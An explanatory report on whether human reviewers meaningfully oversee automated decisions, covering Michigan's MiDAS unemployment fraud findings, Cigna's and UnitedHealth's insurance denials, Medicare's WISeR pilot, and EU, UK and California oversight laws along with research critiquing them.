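The agency took the refund 195 days after the first notices and withdrew the notices 106 days after that. Bauserman had been eligible all along. The reversal came three weeks after Bauserman sued, though that may be a coincidence, since the agency had stopped automated fraud findings in August and had begun to look at cases again. Its reviewers reached the right answer from what Bauserman had already sent, without a new investigation.

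### How many findings were wrong

The best-known figure, a 93% error rate, comes from the state's first re-examination. The Associated Press (2017) reported that reviewers found this rate in the 22,427 cases they had checked by the end of 2016, out of about 53,600. The final count, published in August 2017 in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), separates findings that the computer made alone from those it passed to an investigator.

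| How the agency reached the finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |
| Both | 62,784 | 70% | 44,100 |

The reversal rate probably fell from 93% to 85% because the later figure covers more cases. If the 40,195 cases include the first 22,427, the state reversed about 75% of the rest. The 85% is therefore the better figure for the whole period.

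According to the Talent Investment Agency, most reversals involved people who had received money they were not entitled to but had not meant to cheat. They owed the overpayment but should never have faced the penalty. The 93% figure also leaves out the honest claimants whom MiDAS never accused, so it is not a false-alarm rate.

The two groups in the table held different cases, so the table doesn't prove that investigators halved the errors. The computer could easily close findings based only on a claimant's failure to respond, and these were probably among the weakest, so the cases that reached an investigator may have been stronger to begin with. Investigators also had limited discretion. Lawson found that staff could make fraud findings themselves using the same logic trees, which treated an unanswered questionnaire as fraud. Davison's file shows employees' names beside every step but one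 in the relevant period, and the finding still failed on appeal. The 44% error rate therefore mostly measures how people did when applying the agency's rules, and it represents nearly 10,000 wrong accusations in which an investigator had taken part.

Both rates come from the agency's review of its own work and leave out 4,955 cases that claimants had already taken through appeals. Judges provide an outside check, and the state auditor found that they upheld only 8% of the fraud findings that came before them, compared with 21% of the agency's other decisions, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). Some of the other 92% were sent back to the agency or dismissed, and people who appeal tend to have better cases than people who don't. Still, the 8% is close to the 7% that survived the first state review.

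Determining whether staff or the system had decided a case also depended on a good audit trail. MiDAS put the word "batch" beside each step it had taken automatically and an employee's name beside each step taken by staff. In Kristen Mendyk's file, steps marked "batch" showed the system moving cases from pending to closed within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. The agency's witness nevertheless concluded that an examiner had made the decisions. Without the log, the court would have had little evidence besides the agency's account.

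### Who paid

Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who ran the agency's policy unit, said he had advised against the fraud rules and had been ignored. Sharon Moffett-Massey, the agency's director from April 2014, testified that MiDAS "did what we thought it was to do". She ordered an end to automated fraud findings around August 2015, after staff warned that the system was finding fraud too often. The next month the US Labor Department told the agency that software may not make such findings, and she replied that staff had found no such limit in the regulations. These accounts come from a 2021 opinion in the same suit, also titled *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*.

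Claimants sued the agency, its officials and its suppliers, with very different results. Bauserman's class action, filed against the agency in September 2015, spent years on whether it could go ahead. In 2017 an appeals court ruled that the claims were too late. The Michigan Supreme Court revived most of the case in 2019 by counting the time limit from when the agency took a person's property, but that ruling also reduced the number of people who could claim. In July 2022 the court held 4–3 that people can sue the state for damages when it violates their rights under the state constitution and no other adequate remedy exists. The majority reasoned that a right without a remedy is only a hope. Two of the dissenters argued that only the legislature can create such claims.

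The state agreed to pay $20 million that October, and a judge gave final approval on 29 January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). By then Bauserman's suit was more than eight years old. The settlement covered about 3,000 people, because only those who had lost money without a chance to defend themselves qualified. The agency has estimated that about 40,000 people were wrongly accused, according to Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023). In 2017, the agency had said it was refunding $20.8 million to people whose findings it had reversed. It also dropped criminal charges against 186 people, according to WKAR (2017).

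Cahoo and four others filed the other damages suit in March 2017 against three companies and 19 individuals, seven of them agency employees. FAST argued that it could not be liable under the civil rights statute because MiDAS is not a "person". A federal appeals court had already rejected that argument in 2019, writing that "MiDAS did not create itself". In 2021 Lawson refused to dismiss FAST or CSG from the suit. FAST also said it had followed the agency's directions in good faith, but Lawson pointed out that Michigan law at the time required the agency to designate representatives to examine claims.

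Courts dismissed the claims against most of the officials. In 2023, in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit granted qualified immunity to the last two, Moffett-Massey and Geskey. Qualified immunity protects officials from damages unless they violated a right that earlier cases had clearly established. The remaining plaintiffs had already stopped receiving benefits when the agency accused them, and they lost money only months or years later, after notices and a chance to appeal. The judges found no earlier case close enough to have warned the two officials. They did not decide whether the forms were constitutional. The claims against the two companies were still pending more than six years after the suit began.

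### Fast findings, slow correction

Over 22 months, the computer alone made 40,195 fraud findings, about 60 a day, and the state later reversed about five in six of them. Correcting findings was far slower than making them, and the backlog of appeals waiting for a judge passed 26,000 in April 2015.

Delay by senior officials made the backlog worse. Agency records indicate that officials should have known of the data problem more than a year before August 2015, according to Government Technology. At the average rate, stopping a year earlier would have prevented more than 18,000 computer-only findings that the state later reversed. The software needed no extra staff to continue, so the agency's work did not get visibly harder as the errors accumulated.

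The agency kept collecting debts created by the automatic findings after the findings were turned off. It took $5,983.71 from Mendyk's tax refunds and wages from May 2014 until July 2016, almost a year after the switch-off. Mendyk admitted misreporting wages but said it was a mistake. The agency reconsidered the case in October 2016 and mailed the result to an address where Mendyk no longer lived.

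Halifax's automated filter also made a mistake quickly, but a phone call released the payment within minutes. In Michigan the agency could take a claimant's money before anyone had read their protest, so the burden of the delay fell on the claimant. If collection had waited for a person to confirm each finding, the burden would have fallen on the agency, which would have had to hire reviewers or send fewer accusations. In January 2017 Robert Cleland, a federal judge in a third lawsuit, imposed that rule by barring collection on the disputed findings until staff had reviewed and affirmed each one, the Associated Press (2017) reported. The same week, Governor Rick Snyder signed a law against fraud findings made without human involvement. The agency had stopped making automatic findings seventeen months earlier, and it needed seven more months to finish reviewing the old ones.

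## Health insurance denials: doctors who sign a program's recommendation

Michigan's agency could accuse people of fraud without any employee reading the case, but many states require one of a health insurer's doctors to review a case before the company refuses to pay on medical grounds. These refusals normally carry a doctor's signature, and the disputes are about what the doctor did before signing.

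Insurers can refuse coverage before or after treatment. Under prior authorization, the insurer must agree to cover a treatment before the patient has it, so a refusal can stop the treatment. In claim review, the insurer examines the bill after the treatment and decides whether to pay, and a refusal leaves somebody with a debt. AcademyHealth's *Prior Authorization Reform* (2026) puts the number of prior authorization decisions in 2024 at nearly 53 million in Medicare Advantage alone. Medicare Advantage is the privately run version of Medicare, the federal insurance programme for people who are 65 or older or have disabilities.

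Software can help at either stage. It can compare a diagnosis with the procedure on the bill, pull the relevant pages out of a medical record, or predict how long a patient will need care. The rules about doctors apply to refusals, so an insurer can let software approve any number of cases. Humata Health, which sells such software, describes its product as "built for yes" and uses people for complex cases, according to TechTarget's *Meet the 6 vendors participating in the CMS WISeR Model*.

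### Cigna: 1.2 seconds a claim

In 2010 the insurer Cigna brought in Alan Muney, a former paediatrician, to find savings. Former executives said refusing a claim could cost up to a few hundred dollars, because staff had to enter it, a nurse had to screen it, and a medical director, a doctor employed by the insurer, had to review it. Cigna therefore simply paid for many cheap tests.

Muney's team drew up a list of the tests and procedures that Cigna would accept for each illness. The company called it PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". In 2023, ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, and The Capitol Forum reported how it worked. Software flagged claims in which the procedure did not match the diagnosis, and medical directors signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. Over two months in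 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

At about 1.2 seconds each, the 300,000 denials took about 100 hours of doctors' time. Spending five minutes on each would have taken 25,000 hours, or roughly 75 doctors working full time for the two months. Muney told the reporters that manual review would be inefficient and require hiring many more medical directors.

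Cigna made the medical judgement in PxDx earlier, when it wrote the list. In 2014 the company considered adding to the list a test for nerve damage that it had been paying for without review. Its staff estimated that Cigna would then refuse more than 17,800 claims a year for the test and save about $2.4 million, or some $135 a claim. They also expected the change to "create a negative customer experience", but Cigna added the test. A list like this may be right for most patients, and the doctor's review is supposed to catch the exceptions.

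In the autumn of 2021 a doctor suspected that Nick van Terheyden, who had persistent bone pain, lacked vitamin D, and a $350 blood test confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay, saying the test was not "medically necessary". On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, though only a test could have documented one. An outside reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test, and the company paid.

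Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and called the description of doctors rejecting claims without examining them "incorrect". It also said that these reviews deny nobody care because they take place after treatment. They can't block a test already done, but a patient who has paid $350 for one may refuse the next. Two Cigna members later sued in federal court in California, arguing that the company had broken the state's requirement of a "thorough, fair, and objective" review, The Hospitalist reported.

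### What a reviewer needs before signing

A signature on a refusal implies that a qualified person considered the case and could have decided otherwise. For that to be true, the reviewer needs time to read the case, access to the patient's file, and competence in the kind of medicine involved, since a skin specialist may have little to add about a spinal implant. The reviewer must also be able to overrule the software without a manager's permission, which Michigan's consultants would have required, and without a penalty in pay, ratings or workload. Even a small penalty can be enough, because a busy doctor has a reason to agree if agreeing takes one click and disagreeing takes ten minutes of paperwork.

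PxDx failed as human review because doctors had too little time and too little information. Cigna's medical directors were licensed doctors, but two former directors said that the claims lacked even basic information such as race and gender. It is less clear whether they had real authority to approve a flagged claim. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases each had handled. One of them refused 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. A colleague who spent five minutes on each claim would have finished about 4,000 in that time. ProPublica did not report that Cigna punished slow doctors, but the scorecard would have made them easy to identify.

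### nH Predict and the date of the next review

The dispute over UnitedHealth, another large insurer, concerns a less direct use of software. Its subsidiary naviHealth manages care for Medicare Advantage members who leave hospital but still need nursing or rehabilitation. A tool called nH Predict compares patients with similar past patients to estimate, among other things, how long they will stay in a nursing facility. In a 2023 lawsuit, the families of several patients and other members allege that UnitedHealth used the tool in place of doctors to cut off coverage.

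UnitedHealth denies that its medical directors ever rely on the nH Predict program to refuse care. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), naviHealth employs about 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals and may approve care but not refuse it. When a coordinator cannot establish that care is necessary, the case goes to one of about 122 medical directors, all physicians, who have had eight to twelve weeks of training. The company says the directors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient.

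If that account is right, the doctors had competence, the file and authority. But the company acknowledges that coordinators use nH Predict to help set the dates for reviewing whether a patient still qualifies. Coverage can end only after a review, so a short predicted stay can make it possible to end coverage sooner, even if the doctor never sees the prediction. UnitedHealth says that coordinators use their own clinical judgement to set the schedule. How free they were to do so depends on whether managers rated or disciplined them for departing from the predicted date.

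The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on the evaluation, pay and discipline of coordinators and medical directors, and the records of its AI Review Board, an internal oversight committee. UnitedHealth can withhold the nH Predict tool's source code, data, rules and underlying medical guidelines. The plaintiffs may therefore learn how the company supervised the tool without being able to check its calculations.

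The order also cites a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for this type of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase supports the suspicion but does not show that the software caused it, because UnitedHealth began using the contractor and the tool in the same month. New staff applying stricter policies could have produced a similar rise.

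A judge ruled in February 2025 that the federal Medicare Act overrides most of the original claims. The surviving claims rest on UnitedHealth's contractual promise to its members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. In May 2026 the US District Court for the District of Minnesota moved the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence in support of a class action to September. By August the parties were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence more than a year late, according to Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave* (2026). The court had not yet ruled on whether nH Predict had replaced doctors.

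### WISeR: a required clinician and a fee for each refusal

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, seldom used prior authorization until January 2026. That month the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) began WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), a six-year trial in six states. It covers 13 services that the government considers prone to fraud or misuse, including spinal injections for pain, and skin substitutes, which doctors use to cover wounds. Medicare's spending on skin substitutes had risen by nearly 700% in two years, according to CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays*.

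A private technology company handles the requests in each state. Under CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), a doctor can ask for approval before treating the patient, or treat first and let the company review the claim before Medicare pays. The company's software and clinicians compare the medical records with Medicare's existing criteria, normally within three days, or two if delay would endanger the patient. Before the company refuses a request on medical grounds, a clinician must review it and confirm that it does not meet the criteria. The doctor can resubmit a refused request any number of times and ask to discuss it with a reviewer who has expertise in the condition.

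These rules require that the clinician be competent and have access to the file, but they don't guarantee a minimum amount of time for the review. The three-day limit is a deadline for the company to respond. A formal appeal is also harder to get than a resubmission. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) pointed out that an appeal is available only after the doctor has provided the treatment and billed for it, so somebody has to risk the cost before an official outside the company reviews the case.

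The companies earn a fee for refusals and nothing for approvals, which gives them a reason to refuse. To calculate the fee, CMS takes the average Medicare payment for the service in the area and deducts a percentage for refusals that Medicare was already making in 2025. The company gets 25% of the rest, adjusted for quality. The table uses a hypothetical service that costs Medicare $2,000, with a 5% deduction.

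| Company's quality score | Fee for a refusal | Fee for an approval |
|---|---|---|
| 85–100% | $475.00 | $0 |
| 60–84% | $451.25 | $0 |
| Below 60% | $427.50 | $0 |

The lowest score costs a company 10% of its fees, so a company in the bottom band would need only about 11% more paid refusals to earn as much as one in the top band. CMS also audits decisions and has stronger sanctions, which include withholding payment and removing a company from the trial, according to its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*. It pays only once per patient for a given service, so the company bears the cost of repeated requests. It also withholds or recovers the fee when a resubmission or appeal succeeds. These measures discourage wrong refusals that somebody will contest, but a company still earns the same fee for an uncontested wrong refusal as for a correct one unless an audit finds it.

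The fee goes to the company, so its influence on an individual clinician depends on how the company sets workloads and pay. Critics also worry that clinicians with heavy workloads are prone to automation bias, regardless of their pay.

The early results are poor on speed and unclear on accuracy. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued CMS for its records and published them. One request had gone unanswered for 83 days. Two companies had refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, had refused more than it approved. CMS made Virtix submit a corrective plan for missing deadlines, not for the accuracy of its AI tools, according to the law firm Parker Poe (2026). Another company, Innovaccer, told CMS shortly before the launch that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request automatically until the software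 was ready. High refusal rates could reflect wasteful requests as well as bad reviews, so the totals alone don't show which company did better.

In Texas, the company initially approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after human review, according to an EFF court filing reported by Healthcare Dive. So more than half of the requests that failed at first later succeeded. That is hard to reconcile with a rule that a clinician must review every medical refusal before it goes out. Either the first review was weak or many doctors left out documents and supplied them later, and these problems call for different remedies.

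In a letter in the medical journal *JAMA*, health researchers Neprash and Barnett compared the six pilot states with the rest of the country. In the first six months, spinal injections fell by 15.0% from their earlier level and the other services by 19.5%, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). Neprash said they could not yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot* (Olsen, 2026) reported that the Senate voted in July to keep the trial. In October, CMS deputy administrator Kimberly Brandt conceded that "a lot of things about WISeR" were not working, according to ExecutiveGov.

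### Why reversed appeals are not an error rate

People who argue over these systems often rely on appeal results, but too few people appeal for those results to show how often an insurer's software is wrong. In 2021, insurers issued more than 49 million refusals and people appealed about 0.2% of them, according to federal data reported by PBS News Hour. In a suit against one large Medicare Advantage insurer, the plaintiffs claimed that more than 90% of refusals were overturned on appeal and took this as proof that the insurer's software was usually wrong, according to Mondaq's *Medicare's New AI Payment Review Model*.

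Members of Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans appealed about one in five refusals of prior authorization, and about 80% of those appeals succeeded, according to figures that a congressional committee chair cited and ProPublica reported. Out of 1,000 refusals, that means 200 appeals, of which 160 succeeded and 40 failed. Nobody re-examined the other 800, so Cigna's error rate could be anywhere from 16%, if all 800 were correct, to 96%, if all were wrong.

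As in Michigan, the people who appealed probably had better cases than the rest, so the 800 should contain a smaller share of mistakes. But some people with good cases are too ill to appeal, or decide the bill is not worth the trouble. A reversal is also weak evidence that the first reviewer erred, since the appeal may include records the reviewer never had.

Estimating the error rate requires checking refusals whether or not anyone appealed. Michigan eventually did this for most of its fraud findings. For Medicare Advantage, the inspector general of the US health department drew a random sample of refusals that 15 large insurers had issued in one week of June 2019. Its reviewers found that 13% of the refused prior authorization requests met Medicare's coverage rules, a serious error rate but far below 90%. Bloomberg Government's *Medicare AI Pilot Program’s Lack of Details Worries Critics*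 recounts the 2022 report's conclusion that insurers had routinely refused care that met the criteria.

Low appeal rates also mean that an insurer can keep most of what it gains from a bad rule. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx refusal. For the nerve test, that would mean about 890 appeals a year. Even if every one succeeded, some 16,900 refusals would stand.

### Laws that reserve refusals for clinicians

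California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers from letting AI or other software deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, must make the decision after considering the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. State regulators can inspect the software. Texas and Arizona passed related laws in 2025, and Arizona's requires the medical director to exercise independent judgement on each denial.

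California already required qualified clinicians to make medical refusals, and at Cigna doctors did sign them. SB 1120 is therefore more useful for requiring the clinician to consider the individual patient's history, which a doctor who signs 50 refusals in ten seconds cannot do. The law covers reviewers' competence, their authority and the patient information they must consider, but it sets no minimum time for a review and does not regulate how insurers rate their reviewers. An insurer could formally comply and still score its doctors on speed each month.

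State law also has limited reach. Federal rules govern Medicare and largely displace state regulation of Medicare Advantage, so SB 1120 would not have decided the dispute over nH Predict and does not apply to WISeR. Federal law also exempts self-funded employer health plans from most state insurance rules.

There is little evidence of what these laws have achieved. AcademyHealth observed in August 2026 that nearly all current reform, including state legislation, concerns how prior authorization is carried out, and that whether it works gets too little attention. No published study seems to have compared denials in California before and after SB 1120. Such a study would need data on how long reviewers spend on each case and how often they overrule the software. The public learned how long Cigna's reviewers spent on each case only because reporters obtained the company's internal records.

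## Laws that require a human overseer

California's SB 1120 reserves medical refusals for clinicians. The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law in 2024, requires human oversight of software in many fields. It divides the duty between the companies that develop an AI system or put their name on it (providers) and the organisations that use it (deployers).

The requirement applies only to systems that the act classes as high-risk. Some of these are part of products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as lifts and medical devices. Others are used for purposes the act lists, including hiring, credit scoring, exam marking, public benefits and border control. A provider cannot take a system out of the high-risk class simply by adding a person to the process, according to draft guidelines quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI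 system* (2026).

### Article 14, clause by clause

Article 14 tells providers what their systems must make possible. The table paraphrases the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*.

| Clause | In plain words |
|---|---|
| 1 | The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. |
| 2 | Oversight should prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. |
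| 3 | Oversight must suit the system's risk, autonomy and setting. The provider builds safeguards in, specifies measures for the deployer to carry out, or does both. |
| 4(a) | Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to spot faults and unexpected behaviour. |
| 4(b) | They must be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output. |
| 4(c) | They must be able to interpret the output correctly. |
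| 4(d) | They must be able to disregard or reverse the output, or not use the system at all in a given case. |
| 4(e) | They must be able to interrupt the system so that it stops safely. |
| 5 | When a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this for police, migration, border and asylum work. |

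Clause 4(b) explicitly mentions automation bias, which is unusual in a statute. But it only requires the provider to help overseers remain aware of the bias, which persists even after training.

Article 14 sets no maximum miss rate for overseers and does not require anyone to measure one. A provider could supply a clear manual, a warning and a stop button without ever testing whether people catch planted errors, as Anthropic tested its 1,053 testers. While the act was still a proposal, The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* called for such testing.

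### What the organisation using the system must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers of high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and to support them as needed. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system performs. If they have reason to think it endangers health, safety or rights, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities. Employers must tell workers before using such a system on them, and deployers must tell people when a listed high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them.

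Cigna's batch refusals are a useful test of this wording. Licensed doctors signed them, so the reviewers were probably competent, but Article 26 sets no minimum time for a review. A regulator would have to argue that a reviewer without enough time lacks "necessary support". That is plausible, but the article also leaves deployers free to organise their own staff.

The act helps outsiders more through its record-keeping rules. Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for a period that suits its purpose, and for at least six months. Six months can be too short. Michigan's agency took Grant Bauserman's tax refund after more than six months, when a deployer keeping logs only for the minimum period could already have deleted them.

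A company that breaches these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The fines go to the state, so anyone harmed by a badly supervised system must seek compensation through another legal route.

### Postponed to 2027 and 2028

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July 2026, postponed those dates to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products (Article 1(40)).

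According to the regulation's preamble, the causes were late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national supervisors. Guidance is also late. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) cover only which systems count as high-risk and leave advice on meeting the requirements to later documents.

The delay has a lasting effect because the rules cover a system already in use on the starting date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 and stays much the same could therefore remain exempt indefinitely. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

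The act also misses some automated decisions because it covers only software that infers how to produce its output. Michigan's MiDAS applied fixed rules that officials had written, so the act probably wouldn't cover it. An older European law also covers automated decisions made by fixed rules.

### How much the person must contribute

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person can usually demand that a human look at the case and can contest the result.

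The word "solely" is the weak point of Article 22. If it means that no human took part, an organisation can avoid the article by having an employee click "approve". European regulators therefore advised early on that token human involvement does not exempt a decision.

The EU's Court of Justice closed another loophole in December 2023. A German bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, the country's main credit-scoring company. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused applicants with low scores. The judges also noted that, under SCHUFA's interpretation, applicants would have no way to get their score explained, since the bank could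 not explain it and SCHUFA would have no duty to.

Under the ruling, the software's influence matters more than whether a person is involved, but the ruling gives no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. High agreement is ambiguous, as it was with coding agents, because a loan officer who follows an accurate score 99% of the time may be exercising good judgement. Under Article 22, though, heavy reliance gives the applicant rights against the company that produced the score even if relying on it was not a mistake.

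The UK rewrote its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if it had "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone assessing this must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's characteristics. Ministers can define "meaningful" further. The act also lifted the general restriction on such decisions, keeping it mainly for those that use sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. For other solely automated decisions, organisations must inform the person and let them respond, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. The UK's test is more explicit than the EU's, but failing it has milder consequences.

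California's privacy agency set more detailed requirements for what the human overseer must know and do. Its rules, which the state approved in September 2025, cover software used to make significant decisions about lending, housing, education, work and healthcare. A business is exempt if its human decision-maker knows how to interpret the software's output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Otherwise, the business must notify people in advance and generally let them opt out or appeal to a human who can overturn the result. Businesses that already use such software have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

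A reviewer who signs 50 cases in ten seconds would fail California's second condition. But a conscientious reviewer could meet all three conditions and still miss most of the software's errors, because they cover what the reviewer does, not how often the reviewer is right.

### Green's case against human oversight rules

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted "solely" automated decisions, 14 stressed that officials keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input. All of them assumed that people can spot and correct a program's mistakes. Green found that most research contradicts this assumption and argued that this undermines the whole approach.

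Some of that research comes from real use. London police officers who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they were. American judges do overrule programs that estimate a defendant's risk, but often to detain people the program would have released, and they treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Explanations of how a program reached its answer can even make people trust wrong answers more.

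Green argues that this makes oversight rules harmful as well as ineffective, because they make flawed systems look acceptable. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that scores the risk that a defendant will be arrested again. The court doubted the program's accuracy but relied on judges' discretion to deal with the problem. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green pointed out that a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences.

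Under Green's alternative, before adopting a program, an agency would have to show in writing that the program is reliable and that the decision suits automation. Decisions that depend heavily on individual circumstances suit automation least. If the agency plans to have people oversee the program, it would also have to test that arrangement, first with members of the public in a laboratory and then with the professionals who will do the job. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Green's model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's consent before they use surveillance technology.

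MiDAS would have failed at the first stage of Green's scheme, because whether someone meant to cheat depends on the individual. The scheme would have left fraud findings entirely to people.

### The Joint Research Centre's experiment

The European Commission's scientific service, the Joint Research Centre, tested whether human overseers prevent discrimination. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. The applicants added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes to simulate work. They also received 100 units of experimental money, which grew to 300, and decided how much to repay, as a simulation of borrowing.

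The researchers used the results to train two kinds of model that recommended applicants. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and they strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models left both out. Then 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each chose between two applicants 12 times. Of these, 460 worked without AI, 474 received recommendations from a fair model and 477 from a generic one. The researchers paid them based on how well one applicant they had picked performed, and told those with the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

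The professionals were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent the generic model's discrimination. The fair model reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, partly because some overseers overruled it to suit their own preferences. Before they started, 51% said they favoured male applicants and 60% said they favoured Germans, and people in each country tended to prefer their compatriots.

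This complicates the idea that people simply obey machines. An earlier account of the same experiment, the EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision making* (2024), reported that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". Both descriptions can be true if the advice had a limited effect that was about the same for both models. The warning about the generic model matters more for the AI Act. Clause 4(b) relies on overseers being aware of over-reliance. The warning was similar but concerned discrimination, and people still followed the generic model no less than the fair one.

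The setting may have made oversight look worse than it would be in an office. Overseers saw the same six facts about each applicant that the generic model used, so they had no extra information with which to correct it. They also had a financial reason to follow it, because it predicted performance better. In hiring, the generic model was right 91.3% of the time and the fair one 84.5%, although both figures are probably too high because the researchers did not test the models on separate data. The incentive is realistic, however, since participants said in follow-up interviews that they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness.

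In *No Thoughts Just AI*, a 2025 University of Washington experiment, 528 participants screened job applicants with simulated AI recommendations. They chose applicants of different races at equal rates when they had no recommendations or unbiased ones. When the AI favoured one group, participants favoured that group too, up to 90% of the time.

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of more than a hundred studies of people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses were in making decisions. Combining them reduced performance when the AI was better than the people and improved it otherwise. Organisations usually adopt software because it outperforms their staff, so oversight may do least for accuracy where they most want to automate. But average accuracy is only one purpose of oversight, and a small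 overall loss can be worth accepting if it prevents a few disastrous errors.

### Replies to Green

The best counter-evidence in the cases so far comes from Michigan, where staff who re-examined MiDAS's fraud findings reversed most of them, in Bauserman's case using facts already in the file. Green's evidence is strongest on predictions, where the overseer looks at the same data as the software and has to predict better than it does. Oversight is much more likely to work when the reviewer can find out something new, by reading a letter or phoning the customer. The Berlin research institute HIIG similarly found, in a case study of lending, that human judgement was indispensable for ambiguous applications.

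Green concedes that better working methods may also help. People do better when they have to write down a preliminary decision before seeing the software's suggestion. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) recommends that reviewers justify important decisions in their own words, and that a separate channel verify high-risk actions. These steps take time, so an organisation that adds them without hiring more staff or sending fewer cases to review would get hurried justifications.

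Johann Laux accepts much of Green's evidence but draws a different conclusion. In a paper on "institutionalised distrust", Laux proposes treating overseers as democracies treat officials, on the assumption that some will be incompetent or have bad incentives. Overseers would have limited powers and terms, make decisions in groups and have to give reasons. Their work would be transparent, and people could challenge it in court. This would keep a human in the process while relying less on any one person's vigilance.

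Group decisions help only if the members make different mistakes. Suppose each of two reviewers misses 30% of errors. Both will miss only 9% if their mistakes are unrelated, but could miss close to 30% if the same things tend to mislead them. Two reviewers who see the same biased recommendation are likely to lean the same way. The AI Act's rule on facial recognition addresses this by requiring two people to verify a match separately, but it permits exemptions for the police, who can do the most harm with a false match.

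Green's demand for democratic approval is harder to defend than the demand for evidence. An elected body can approve an untested system as readily as an agency can, and its approval may make the system harder to criticise. In July the US Senate voted to keep the WISeR trial before researchers could say whether the care it had prevented was wasteful. Democratic approval also has no obvious equivalent at a bank or a private insurer. Testing the overseers before launch would work in both public agencies and private companies, and it is the part of Green's proposal that Article 14 most plainly lacks.

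### The moral crumple zone

Green's worry about who takes the blame builds on *Moral Crumple Zones*, a 2019 paper by the anthropologist Madeleine Elish. The title refers to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. Blaming the operator of an automated system similarly protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. After ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots with little practice in flying by hand at high altitude suddenly had to do so. Public accounts focused more on their errors than on how automation had eroded the skills they needed.

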